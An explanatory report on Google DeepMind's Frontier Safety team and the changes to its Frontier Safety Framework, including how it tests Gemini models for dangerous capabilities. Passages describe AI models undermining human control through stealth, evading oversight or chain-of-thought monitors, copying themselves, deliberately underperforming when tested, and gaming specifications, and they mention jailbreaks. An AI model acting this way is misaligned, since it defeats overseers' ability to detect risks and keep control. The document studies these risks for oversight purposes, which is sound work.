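# Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Team and the Frontier Safety Framework

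## What is the Frontier Safety team, and how did the framework come about?

Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, develops the Gemini models. Its Frontier Safety team tests the most capable of those models for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as automating cyberattacks or guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon. The team also coordinated the writing of the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's published rules for detecting and handling such risks. Google released the framework on 17 May 2024 and has revised it three times since, most recently in April 2026.

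### Why a company tests for dangerous abilities

A large AI model acquires its abilities in training without its developers choosing each one, and they find out what it can do partly by trying it. Google DeepMind's 2023 post *An early warning system for novel AI risks* lists abilities that future models might plausibly acquire by default: carrying out cyberattacks, deceiving people in conversation, manipulating them into harmful acts, helping to design weapons, and operating other high-risk AI systems on cloud computers. Harm could come from people who misuse a model, or from the model itself if training has left it with aims that its developers did not intend, which researchers call a failure of alignment.

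The testing has to come early because some of the damage is hard to undo. If outsiders obtain a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up), they may be able to remove the safeguards the developer trained into the model. A developer that learns of a dangerous ability in advance can still delay the release, restrict access, or tighten security around the weights. DeepMind's researchers did not expect tests to catch every risk, because some risks depend on social, political and economic conditions that no test of a model will reveal.

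The framework turns this into a procedure built on thresholds, which Google calls Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). A CCL is a level of ability at which a model, without safeguards, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google sets each CCL by tracing the main ways a model could cause harm in a field, then working out the smallest set of abilities it would need to do so. For example, one of the biology CCLs in version 1.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* is the ability to significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats.

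An early warning evaluation is a test that shows how close a model is to a CCL before it gets there. In 2024, Google planned to test its models at every sixfold increase in "effective compute" (a measure that combines model size, data, computing power and better algorithms) and after every three months of fine-tuning. It wanted models to pass these tests at least one such interval before reaching the CCL, so that none could cross it between two rounds of testing. A pass is therefore a warning, and the model may still be some way from the CCL. In the current version, 3.1, of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), an "alert threshold" triggers the warning, and it can draw on expert judgement as well as test scores.

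The framework follows an approach called "responsible capability scaling", which means deciding in advance which abilities would call for stronger safeguards, testing for those abilities as models improve, and having the safeguards planned by the time models gain them. Google's competitors Anthropic and OpenAI had already adopted versions of this approach in 2023, in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Google cited both in version 1.0 and thanked METR, a research non-profit that tests frontier models, for its expertise on the subject.

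### From research to company rules

Since 2016, DeepMind has had a team working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, recall that for much of that time the researchers favoured conceptual approaches to alignment that might scale to superhuman systems, and kept away from Gemini's day-to-day priorities. Testing for dangerous abilities led part of the group to work on models that Google was about to release.

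"Model evaluation for extreme risks", a 2023 paper whose lead author was the DeepMind researcher Toby Shevlane, laid the groundwork for the framework. Its co-authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, several universities and policy institutes, and the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation project later became METR. The paper proposed testing whether a model is capable of threatening security, exerting influence or evading oversight, and whether it tends to use its abilities to cause harm. As a rule of thumb, it suggested treating a system as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is badly aligned.

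That assumption, which shaped much of what followed, lets a developer warn of danger based on a model's abilities alone, without predicting who will use the model or determining what it is disposed to do. The CCLs work the same way. This standard is also cautious, because a model can cross a threshold without ever causing harm.

In March 2024 the team moved from a proposal to working tests with the publication of "Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities", whose lead author was Mary Phuong. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) describes a suite of tests that focuses on language models acting as autonomous agents. The researchers tried the suite on DeepMind's best models. They also worked on early warning, using predictions from expert forecasters and methods for estimating how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails.

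The framework followed two months later. In the launch post, Dragan and colleagues wrote that the Frontier Safety team "coordinated the cross-functional effort" behind it, and that the team's job was to advance the science of assessing frontier risk and refine the framework accordingly. They called this first version exploratory. They thought the models of the time could not yet pose the risks it addressed, and they aimed to implement it fully by early 2025.

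Judging by the acknowledgements, "cross-functional" was a fair description. Google credits eight people with developing version 1.0, including Lewis Ho, Rohin Shah and Dave Orr. It names seven more as leaders, including Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, and thanks 26 other contributors, including Phuong and Shevlane. Some of those named are senior Google executives outside DeepMind, such as Kent Walker and James Manyika.

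Shah has said that getting the framework published took a long effort to persuade people. Because Google is not a start-up, quick approval from Hassabis and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg would not have been enough. The rules had to cover many different uses of Google's models across the company, whereas a smaller developer might have only one chatbot and one API, so the team had to involve many people who had a say. Shah takes the outcome as evidence that DeepMind is serious about AGI safety, because otherwise those people would have ignored the team and the framework would never have appeared.

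Part of his case is about timing. The AI Seoul Summit opened on 21 May 2024, four days after the launch. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* announced that 16 companies, including Google, had agreed to Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Any signatory without a published safety framework would produce one, explaining how it would measure the risks of its frontier models and when it would consider a severe risk intolerable. The companies were to define those thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025. In the most extreme cases, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. Tom Lue, DeepMind's general counsel and one of the leaders named in version 1.0, welcomed the agreement as a way to establish best practices among leading developers.

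Google published its framework before the public promise to write one, and Shah reasons that nothing external was forcing its managers to cooperate. But the gap was only four days. On the day of the launch, *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* (Albergotti, 2024) reported that the company would discuss the framework in Seoul the following week, and two of its main competitors had published theirs months earlier. The managers who approved it may have cared about severe risks, wanted a framework to present in Seoul, or both. The longer record of research is better evidence of interest inside DeepMind, since the 2023 paper came out a year before the summit.

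### The people

In August 2024, Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr led the wider group that included the Frontier Safety team. Shane Legg was the group's executive sponsor, a senior figure who backs a team without running it. Several people who shaped the early work have since changed jobs.

- Rohin Shah helped to write versions 1.0 and 2.0 of the framework. He leads the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, as Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, confirm.
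- Mary Phuong has moved from testing for dangerous abilities to defending against models that might have them. According to MATS's *Mary Phuong*, a profile from a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, she works on DeepMind's Frontier Safety Loss of Control team, which tries to ensure that misaligned models inside the company could not cause severe harm even if they tried.
- Toby Shevlane has left. Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025) names him as a co-founder of Mantic, a London company that uses AI to forecast world events.
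- Dave Orr has left too. He was Director of Engineering for AI Safety and Alignment at DeepMind, the title in Stanford Law School's *David Orr*, a speaker's profile. Orr now describes himself as Safeguards lead at Anthropic.
- Allan Dafoe, whose own team at DeepMind works on the governance of AI, co-signed the launch post and was among the leaders of the first two versions.
- Anca Dragan ran DeepMind's whole AI Safety and Alignment organisation in 2024. Helen King co-signed the launch post with her and Dafoe, and Four Flynn joined the framework's leaders for version 2.0. All three were at DeepMind in September 2025, when, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported, they announced the third version together.
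- Shane Legg was still at DeepMind in December 2025, with the title of chief AGI scientist, in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), an episode of the company's podcast.

All five people whom Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) credits with developing version 2.0 had also worked on version 1.0. Ho, Shah, Celine Smith and Claudia van der Salm were among its developers, and Joslyn Barnhart was a contributor. Google thanked only one outside adviser, METR, for version 1.0 in 2024. Nine months later it thanked seven organisations for version 2.0, including the UK's AI Safety Institute, as well as Apollo Research and Redwood Research, which study how AI systems might deceive or escape control.

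### A small team, then a large programme

In 2024 the Frontier Safety team was one of the two halves of the AGI Safety and Alignment Team. The other half worked on alignment, including methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors and for reading a model's internal workings. The whole group grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in 2024 up to August, nearly doubling in about twenty months. By August 2024 it had between 30 and 50 members, depending on who is counted. That range leaves out the people who worked on the safety of existing products but includes the alignment researchers, so the Frontier Safety team itself was smaller, perhaps much smaller.

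A unit of that size could write tests and draft a policy, but it could not by itself build safeguards into every Google product that runs on Gemini. Shah and Farquhar give the example of probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity for signs of misuse. Probes were complex to deploy because they touch so many parts of Google's computing infrastructure, which explains why the work spread beyond the team. Shah and Farquhar, who both helped write the framework, credit it with getting the company to start on such safeguards well before it needed them.

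By mid-2026, separate groups handled different parts of the work, and they did not all report to the same place. Shah's team still conducts risk assessments with partner teams to determine whether a model is near a CCL. Those partners provide some of the tests, including the research on harmful manipulation and cyberattacks.

The Loss of Control team is also part of Shah's group. DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Loss of Control* (2026), a job advertisement from June, describes the team's main task as preparing Google for the internal use of AI systems that might be misaligned. Its engineers build monitors that watch such systems for dangerous behaviour, plan how to respond when a monitor raises an alarm, and look for ways a system might get around the monitors.

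A different team, Frontier Safety Mitigation, works on safeguards against misuse. In another advertisement, Google DeepMind places it within Gemini Safety, the group responsible for the safety training of the Gemini models. Staff there attack the models before launch to find weaknesses, and they develop defences, both inside the model and around it, against its use for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. Shah's team also contributes, though "less centrally", as Shah and Farquhar put it. They write that their own team did much of the relevant work when the framework first came out, and that Frontier Safety now extends across "a huge number of teams" at Google.

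The organisation above these groups has also been changing. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive, which Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) describes the move as part of a major restructuring that followed delayed models and a series of prominent departures. Later that month, *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reported that Google would transfer an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs in early September. Global affairs is closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work, and some employees feared that the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks in new models. The team's name doesn't match any of the Frontier Safety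 groups, but the employees' fears suggest that its work overlaps with theirs.

The phrase "the Frontier Safety team" has therefore changed its meaning. In 2024 it meant a small unit that built the first tests and coordinated version 1.0, working within the AGI Safety and Alignment Team. By 2026 it had become shorthand for a programme shared by several units, some under Shah and some not. Many teams worked together on a recent Gemini risk assessment, and an outsider cannot easily tell which of them made a given judgement.

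## What does the framework require, and how have its rules changed?

Version 3.1 of the framework, which Google published on 17 April 2026, is now in force. It is the newest version on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page, and Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026) reported on 23 September that Google had listed nothing later. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, still assesses the model against the two kinds of threshold that version 3.1 set up.

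The rules cover frontier models, whose general abilities are close to or exceed those of Google's other models. Google counts all versions built on the same foundational training run as one model. Each model gets a full assessment before its first release, but upgraded versions get one only under certain conditions.

### The seven thresholds

Version 3.1 has five CCLs. Google also added two Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which are lower thresholds for risks of significant but not severe harm. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and ML R&D for machine learning research and development.

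| Threshold | What a model at this level does | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift level 1 (CCL) | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber uplift level 1 (CCL) | Helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation level 1 (CCL, exploratory) | Can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in certain high-stakes settings, adding expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
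| ML R&D acceleration level 1 (CCL) | Has already sped up AI development, so that progress is substantially faster than historical rates | 3 |
| ML R&D automation level 1 (CCL) | Can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost | 4 |
| CBRN uplift (TCL) | Helps the same people enough to create a material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm | None given |
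| Stealth and situational awareness (TCL) | Can learn enough about its setting, and evade basic oversight well enough, that Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control without further safeguards | None given |

"Uplift" is the extra help a model gives someone towards a harmful goal, and Google measures it against a world without generative AI. A model can therefore cross a threshold even if rival chatbots already offer the same help, though Google may consider those rivals when it later decides whether the risk is acceptable. The two CBRN thresholds differ mainly in the words "significant" and "severe". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of the research institute GovAI, points out that Google does not explain where one ends and the other begins.

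The security levels grade protection against theft of a model's weights. They follow a scale from the research institute RAND, but Google adopts only RAND's goals for each level and leaves the concrete measures open. Level 2+ is Google's own addition. It takes RAND's level 2 as a baseline and adds protection against insiders and against well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. The additions may include:

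- teams dedicated to insider risk, with background checks and identity checks for staff who have sensitive access
- reviews of training data for signs of tampering
- isolated environments for processing untrusted inputs
- exercises in which testers imitate well-resourced attackers
- a round-the-clock search for intruders, with staff ready to respond.

At level 3, further controls may stop anyone from accessing the weights on their own. Level 4 may isolate the weights more completely and strengthen the data centres.

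Level 2+ is not designed to stop a government. Google accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks. It argues that automated defences and social adaptation would limit the damage from a theft, so stronger security is probably not worth the harm to innovation. This argument depends on defenders adapting quickly. Google is more cautious about ML R&D, because a thief with enough computing power could use the stolen model to build more dangerous ones, but it stresses that the whole industry must adopt level 4.

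### One model, five stages

Suppose Google trains a new Gemini model that turns out to be good enough at hacking to cross the cyber CCL.

Much of the first stage, risk identification, takes place before the model exists. Google has chosen four risk areas (CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, and ML R&D together with misalignment) and developed scenarios for how harm could occur in each. It also keeps looking for other areas to add.

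Google next does an inherent risk assessment, which estimates what the model could contribute to those scenarios without safeguards. It does a "critical capability assessment" before the model's first external deployment. Testers run early warning evaluations and try to give the model the tools and computing time that a capable attacker might add. They may also use outside tests and evidence from models already in use. In this case, they conclude that the model has reached the CCL.

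Mitigation should already be under way by then. Once a model reaches the alert threshold below a CCL, Google analyses the risk and draws up a response plan, consulting internal and external experts "as needed". If the model is far from the CCL and its risks are acceptable, the plan may simply reset the alert threshold. For the hacking model, Google would instead protect the weights to level 2+ and develop safeguards against misuse, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, verifying users, and finding and patching jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards). The rules do not prescribe a fixed set of measures, and Google may wait until the model reaches the threshold to choose them.

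The fourth stage is the residual risk assessment, which covers the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Staff attack the protected model, run automated tests and estimate how likely real attackers are to succeed. They may also consider how widely Google plans to release the model and whether its abilities could improve after the assessment. Because this model has reached a CCL, the assessment also needs a safety case, which is a reviewable written argument that the risks are acceptable. A model that has reached only a TCL needs a residual risk assessment but no safety case.

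The last stage is risk acceptance, in which "the appropriate governance function" must find the residual risk acceptable, taking the safety case into account, before external deployment. Google does not say which body this is or who sits on it. After launch, Google monitors for incidents and sends any material change in the safety case back for review. If a model at a CCL poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google "aims" to share relevant information with government authorities.

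An upgraded version of the same model would first get a lighter check. Google would repeat the full assessment only if the upgrade brought meaningful new abilities or a material gain in performance, and Google believed this could undermine its case for accepting the risk.

### When less protection is enough

Most of the steps above apply only to external deployment, meaning release to anyone outside Google. For the three kinds of misuse, Google requires no deployment safeguards before its own staff use the model or train it further. Google could therefore use the hacking model internally before anyone had approved its safety case, provided that it judged the security of the model's weights adequate. Google considers its ordinary controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, enough to deal with misuse by employees.

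The ML R&D thresholds have a stricter rule, because a badly aligned model could do harm even if it is only used inside the company. Google must review the remaining risk before any "high-risk internal deployment", such as letting the model build security infrastructure or automate AI research. The same requirement applies to the stealth TCL. Google can still train a model further before deployment safeguards are in place.

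Google may also skip the capability assessment for a low-risk external deployment, such as a release to a few trusted testers, if the governance function would accept the risk even assuming the model had reached a threshold. If that threshold is a CCL, there must still be a safety case.

Google can also take the rest of the market into account. For example, if a rival's public model is just as good at hacking and has weaker safeguards, Google may reason that releasing its own adds little risk. A limited release, or evidence that few people attempt this kind of misuse, can also justify weaker safeguards. Google's security may fall below the recommended level if it matches what others apply to similar models, or if Google judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. The levels in the table are therefore recommendations that Google can depart from.

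The reasoning about rivals makes sense for any single release, since an attacker whom Gemini refuses could use another model. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) similarly describes security as a collective-action problem, because one company's precautions lose much of their social value if others do not take them.

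Under an exemption specific to the stealth TCL, Google may accept the risk without relying on safeguards if it judges the model "very unlikely" to have the dispositions that would make it dangerous. This departs from the 2023 principle of judging a model by its abilities alone.

### Which risks the four versions cover

Version 1.0, from May 2024, had seven CCLs: two for biology, two for cyberattacks, two for ML R&D and one for autonomy. The autonomy CCL covered a model that could acquire resources and use them to run extra copies of itself on rented hardware. Google also described five levels of security and four levels of deployment safeguards, but did not say which levels would apply to each CCL.

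Version 2.0, released in February 2025, recommended RAND security level 2 for the CBRN and cyber thresholds, and levels 3 and 4 for ML R&D. It also replaced the tiers of deployment safeguards with a single procedure, built around a safety case, for every misuse CCL. The procedure came from the third of the old tiers, in which Google had planned to keep incidents "below a prespecified amount" and have a red team (people who play the attackers) confirm this before launch. The new version dropped that measurable target and required only that a governance body find the safety case adequate.

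Version 2.0 also extended the biology field to chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its only CCL there concerned "low-resourced" actors. No later threshold has directly replaced the 2024 one for helping a PhD-level expert develop new biological threats. Google also dropped the autonomy field, explaining in a footnote that its new section on misalignment covered most of the advanced risk and that misuse of autonomous models called for no more than level 2 security.

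That new section dealt with "deceptive alignment", the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. Google set two levels of "instrumental reasoning" for this risk. At the first, a model would have enough stealth and awareness of its situation that, without extra safeguards, Google could no longer rule out its undermining human control. The remedy was an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. At the second level, monitoring would not be enough, and Google listed the remedy as future work.

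In September 2025 Google added harmful manipulation to the framework and merged the two cyber thresholds into one. It kept both levels of instrumental reasoning but called them "illustrative only" and gave no rules for when the risk is acceptable. In version 2.0 Google had said it believed monitoring was "an effective mitigation", but it now called monitoring "one possible mitigation".

Version 3.1 brought misalignment back into the binding rules by merging it with ML R&D. The stealth TCL uses almost the same definition as the first instrumental reasoning level, and a model that reaches this TCL now needs periodic risk assessments. But Google moved that ability to a lower tier, from a possible source of severe harm to one of significant harm, and removed the second level. A model that can defeat monitoring of its reasoning therefore falls under the same TCL as one that can only evade basic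 oversight, and Google would have to tell them apart in its risk assessment.

The same update raised the recommended security for the CBRN, cyber and manipulation CCLs from level 2 to 2+. Google left its reasons for those levels almost unchanged, including the argument that the people who would gain most from CBRN help are unlikely to be skilled enough to steal the weights. That argument is a better reason for not recommending level 3 than for raising the level to 2+.

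### Firmer and looser wording

Google has changed its definition of the lower ML R&D threshold twice. In 2024 it defined the threshold as a model that could significantly accelerate research at a leading laboratory, for instance by making algorithms improve at "3X" the pace. Version 2.0 described a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, for example to "2x" the rate of 2020–2024. Version 3.0 dropped the number and the dates, and version 3.1 keeps that wording.

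The change from 3X to 2x does not necessarily make the threshold stricter, because the first figure measured algorithmic progress and the second measures AI progress as a whole. The change of verb may matter more, because since version 3.0 a model reaches this CCL only when someone "has" used it to accelerate progress. Google can check that against its own research records, which is easier than predicting what a model could do. But the extra security may come only after the acceleration has begun, unless an alert threshold gives warning early enough.

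The upper ML R&D threshold became easier to reach. Version 1.0 described a model that automates the whole research process at "a fraction of human labor costs", but now a model that costs about as much as the staff it replaces can qualify. The new wording also makes the test more concrete by referring to "any team of researchers at Google".

Version 3.0 also removed the number from the cyber threshold. Version 2.0 had specified a tenfold cut in the cost of high-impact attacks, compared with using the AI tools of 2024. The measure is now expected harm "at severe scale", compared with having no generative AI. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) says Google "sharpened" its definitions to identify the most critical threats. The new baseline counts more of a model's help as uplift, and harm is closer than cost to what the rules are meant to prevent, but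 outsiders can no longer compare a test result with a published figure.

Google's testing schedule has also become less exact. Version 2.0 replaced the fixed intervals of version 1.0 with the word "regularly". Version 3.0 tied the full assessment to a model's first external deployment and to later gains in its ability. Version 3.1 limited this second trigger to gains that could undermine the case for accepting the risk. Google still describes testing throughout development, but it requires a full assessment of a new model only before release, and the model may do a great deal of work inside the company before then.

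The commitment to pause has also weakened. In 2024, Google wrote that it "would put on hold" the deployment or development of a model that reached the evaluation thresholds before suitable safeguards were ready, or else add protocols such as more precise tests. Because of that second option, this was not a firm promise to stop. In version 2.0, the response plan "may involve" a hold until adequate safeguards are available. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 do not mention a hold. They still bar the public release of a model with an unacceptable safety case, which in practice is a pause on release. For development, they state when Google will consider it acceptable to continue, but not what happens if those conditions are not met.

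Other changes made the rules firmer. Version 2.0 required a review of the safety case only before "general availability", an unrestricted public launch. In version 3.0, Google extended the review to all external deployments and, for ML R&D, to large-scale internal ones. Version 3.1 replaced "large scale" with "high-risk", which covers small but sensitive uses and leaves out large, harmless ones. Google also removed version 2.0's warning that its adoption of the rules might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Version 3.1 also changed "if, for example" to "if" before the conditions for accepting a risk, so they are no longer presented as examples.

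Version 2.0 of the framework was the most specific about who makes decisions. It named three bodies that might approve a response plan: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council was also to review periodically how the company was carrying out the framework. Version 3.0 named none of them. Version 3.1 has a new one-paragraph section on governance, which says that Google has clearly defined and allocated responsibilities and has procedures for escalating concerns. It does not name any council or say who could block a launch. The same councils may still do this work, but the published rules no longer commit Google to using them.

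In version 3.0, Google also promised to update the framework at least once a year. In version 3.1, Google promises only to review the framework that often. So far, it has released each new version within nine months of the last.

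## How does the team test models, and what has it found in Gemini?

To apply its thresholds, Google needs tests that show how close a model is to them. The Frontier Safety team published its first suite in March 2024, in "Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities". In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk that July, Phuong (2024) explained how the tests worked and how the early Gemini models had done.

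### The first suite of tests

For most of the tests, the researchers turned the model into an agent, a program that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps. One tool was a text-based web browser, which listed the elements of each page so that the model could choose its next action.

The team tested hacking with three sets of capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player has to find and exploit a deliberate security flaw. People design these puzzles mostly for fun and training. The agent had to solve them by itself. The sets covered different hacking skills and ranged from simple exercises to more realistic ones.

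The persuasion tests needed human participants. Each of them talked to a model that was trying to win them over or get them to do something, and the researchers looked at four kinds of influence:

- building rapport, which the participant rated afterwards
- covert manipulation
- telling lies and keeping them consistent
- openly arguing for something against the participant's own interest.

Other tests concerned self-proliferation, in which a model earns money and pays for more copies of itself. This was the threat behind the autonomy CCL in version 1.0 of the framework, though Phuong considered it one of the less likely threats. The team broke it into smaller tasks, such as building a product that people would pay for or editing a podcast so that a celebrity seemed to ask for donations. In related tests of machine learning skill, the agent had to do simple training runs or reproduce a research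 paper from scratch.

The last group tested self-reasoning, a model's ability to work out facts about itself and its surroundings, including the safeguards around it, and use them in a task. The team wanted to know when models would gain this ability, because developers would then need stricter safeguards. The framework's stealth TCL now covers much the same ability.

None of the tests Phuong presented measured how much a model helps with biological weapons, although two of the seven CCLs at the time concerned them. She did cite an OpenAI study in which people with access to a language model planned a slightly better biological attack than people without it.

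Phuong said the suite's tests had only a "very rough" link to the threats they were meant to represent. They were also not yet "at threshold", meaning that even a high score would not have justified drastic action. In hacking, for example, the team had many easy challenges and some harder ones, but no very difficult ones. A model that failed these tests was therefore probably far from a CCL.

### Measuring how close a model came

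A pass-or-fail test gives little warning that a model is close to succeeding, because two models can fail the same task even though one made no progress and the other missed a single step. The team therefore tried to measure how much help a model would need to finish the task.

Phuong described three ways to do this. The researchers could split a task into smaller ones and use the results to predict how often the model would complete the whole task. They could have a person choose the best of several options the model proposed. If neither worked, they could record a person solving the task and measure how likely the model would have been to take the same steps. Combining the three gave the amount of help in bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options.

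In an invented example, a model proposes 8 options at each of three steps, and a person picks the best one each time. Each choice supplies log2(8) = 3 bits of information, so the person supplies 9 bits in total. If only one option works at each step and the model chose at random instead, it would succeed about once in 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 attempts.

If a later model needed a person to choose between only 2 options at each step, it would need 3 bits of help and would succeed on its own about once in 8 attempts. Both models would usually fail a pass-or-fail test, but the later one would be much closer to success.

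Recorded human solutions can be converted into bits of help in the same way. If a model gives a probability of 1/16 to the step the person took, it needs −log2(1/16) = 4 bits of help at that step.

Phuong hoped this number would change fairly smoothly from one model to the next, so that the team could plot it over time and estimate when a model would need no help. She called the work "initial" and said very little research of this kind was under way. The measure also depends on the helper. A helper who chooses badly makes the model look worse than it is, and so does a recorded solution if the model would have solved the task in a different way. Even with a perfect measure, the team would have to guess whether progress will continue at the same speed.

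### Early scores and forecasts

Gemini 1.5 Pro followed Gemini 1.0 Ultra within about three months and scored about 20% higher on most tests and 10% higher on some of the persuasion measures. The team then spent a few weeks on elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and computing time to get the best performance from a model. This raised scores by roughly another 30%. Phuong did not say whether these figures were percentage points or relative gains.

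A few weeks of work on existing models thus raised the scores by at least as much as a new model had. Attackers can do the same kind of work after a release, so a low score means little unless the testers have tried hard to raise it. Phuong concluded that the team needed harder tests and, because the trend was so steep, clear thresholds for action.

The team had also asked superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, when frontier models would reach certain critical levels. In late 2023, the forecasters predicted that models would reach some of these levels in 2025 or 2027.

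### From Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 3.1

DeepMind researchers later built a harder hacking benchmark, with 50 challenges that cover every stage of a cyberattack. They wrote new challenges so models could not have seen the answers in training. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of the 50: both of the simplest, 6 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded in 16% of 1,270 attempts. The researchers judged that it could neither carry out a whole attack nor significantly help with a high-impact one.

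Gemini 2.5 Pro, a "thinking" model that reasons before it answers, followed in 2025. The Gemini Team's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) presented it as Google's most capable model yet. The AI Agent Index, a database of AI agents hosted by MIT, lists the tests Google used on it. The hacking tests came from the 2024 suite and the newer benchmark. Google tested autonomy with RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks from METR. It tested deceptive alignment with its own tests from a 2025 paper led by Phuong. Google concluded that the model had not reached the first CCL for autonomy or cyber uplift, or either level of instrumental reasoning.

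By November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro came out, Google was publishing a separate framework report alongside the model card, a short document that describes a model and its limits. In the report, Google DeepMind assessed cyber risk by how much the model could cut the cost of high-impact attacks, although version 3.0 of the framework had dropped cost from the cyber CCL two months earlier. Cost is easier to estimate from tests than harm, which also depends on how many people attack and how well their targets defend themselves. In a review titled *Gemini 3*, the blogger thezvi called the report frustrating to read but did not believe that the model posed a frontier safety problem.

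Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber but not the CCL. The same was true of its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) introduced in February as its most advanced model for complex tasks. In the passage reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Google says that the new model was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro but still did not give enough uplift to reach the CCL, and that the company would continue to deploy safeguards. The two models got the same result although one was more capable, so the result alone doesn't show how far a model is from the CCL. A continuous measure, like the one the team was working on in 2024, could show that distance.

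Google then released a series of smaller models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists cards for Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash between May and September 2026. The August card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, mentions continuing work against jailbreaks and says the company had "recently strengthened the mitigations across Frontier Safety".

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented it in *Gemini 4 Argon* as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence. The first users were a select group of cyber defenders in Google's Fairwind Program. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that they could use the model without its guardrails. Google said Argon had already found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide.

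A model that finds such flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, and a head start gives defenders time to fix some of the flaws first. In this first stage, Google relied on choosing its users carefully, because the model would not refuse their requests. About two weeks later, on 13 October, it opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

#### What Google assessed

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* assesses the model against the CCLs for CBRN threats, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and all three assessments include independent external testing. The assessment of the ML R&D and stealth thresholds has no separate section on external testing. Some of that testing would be hard for outsiders to do, because the ML R&D thresholds depend partly on what happens inside Google.

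For CBRN, Google also considered whether Argon might notice that it was being tested and do badly on purpose. If a model can do this, a low score no longer shows that it lacks an ability. The 2024 self-reasoning tests checked for an early form of this skill.

Google saw "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, meaning that the whole process, from idea to finished model, had not become much faster. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved. Both findings suggest that the model is below the two ML R&D CCLs, since the lower one requires a substantial speed-up and the upper one requires full automation.

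The two findings are consistent if the slowest steps limit the pace of research. In a hypothetical project where coding takes up a fifth of the time, if AI made the coding ten times faster, the project would still take 0.8 + 0.2/10 = 82% as long as before. AI can therefore automate much of the work before the overall pace changes much, and the pace may then jump when AI takes over the last slow steps. Measuring past acceleration would give little warning of that jump, so the second finding deserves as much attention as the first.

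Google also made a broader assessment of the risk of losing control of the model, and separately assessed the model's alignment. In the alignment assessment, it looked for cheating, overreach and specification gaming, in which a model follows an instruction literally but defeats its purpose.

#### Safeguards for the wider release

Dragan and Popa (2026) explained Google's approach to the model's safety and security in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published on the day of the wider release. According to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, an Italian news report based on their post, the model refused dangerous requests in Google's internal tests. These included requests to write code to exploit a software flaw or help make a biological weapon. The report adds that Google blocks more CBRN prompts than it did with earlier models.

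Three layers of protection guard against jailbreaks while the model is in use. The first analyses the request and the conversation around it. The second uses internal components to detect harmful inputs that look innocent. The third monitors the model's reasoning throughout and cuts off a conversation that becomes dangerous. If a disguised request gets past the first layer, the others may still stop it, unless the same trick defeats all three.

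Google ran coverage evaluations of its misuse safeguards for cyber and CBRN requests, and tested how well they resisted jailbreaks in cyber and in chemical and biological harm. The two checks complement each other because a filter that catches every plain request may still miss a disguised one.

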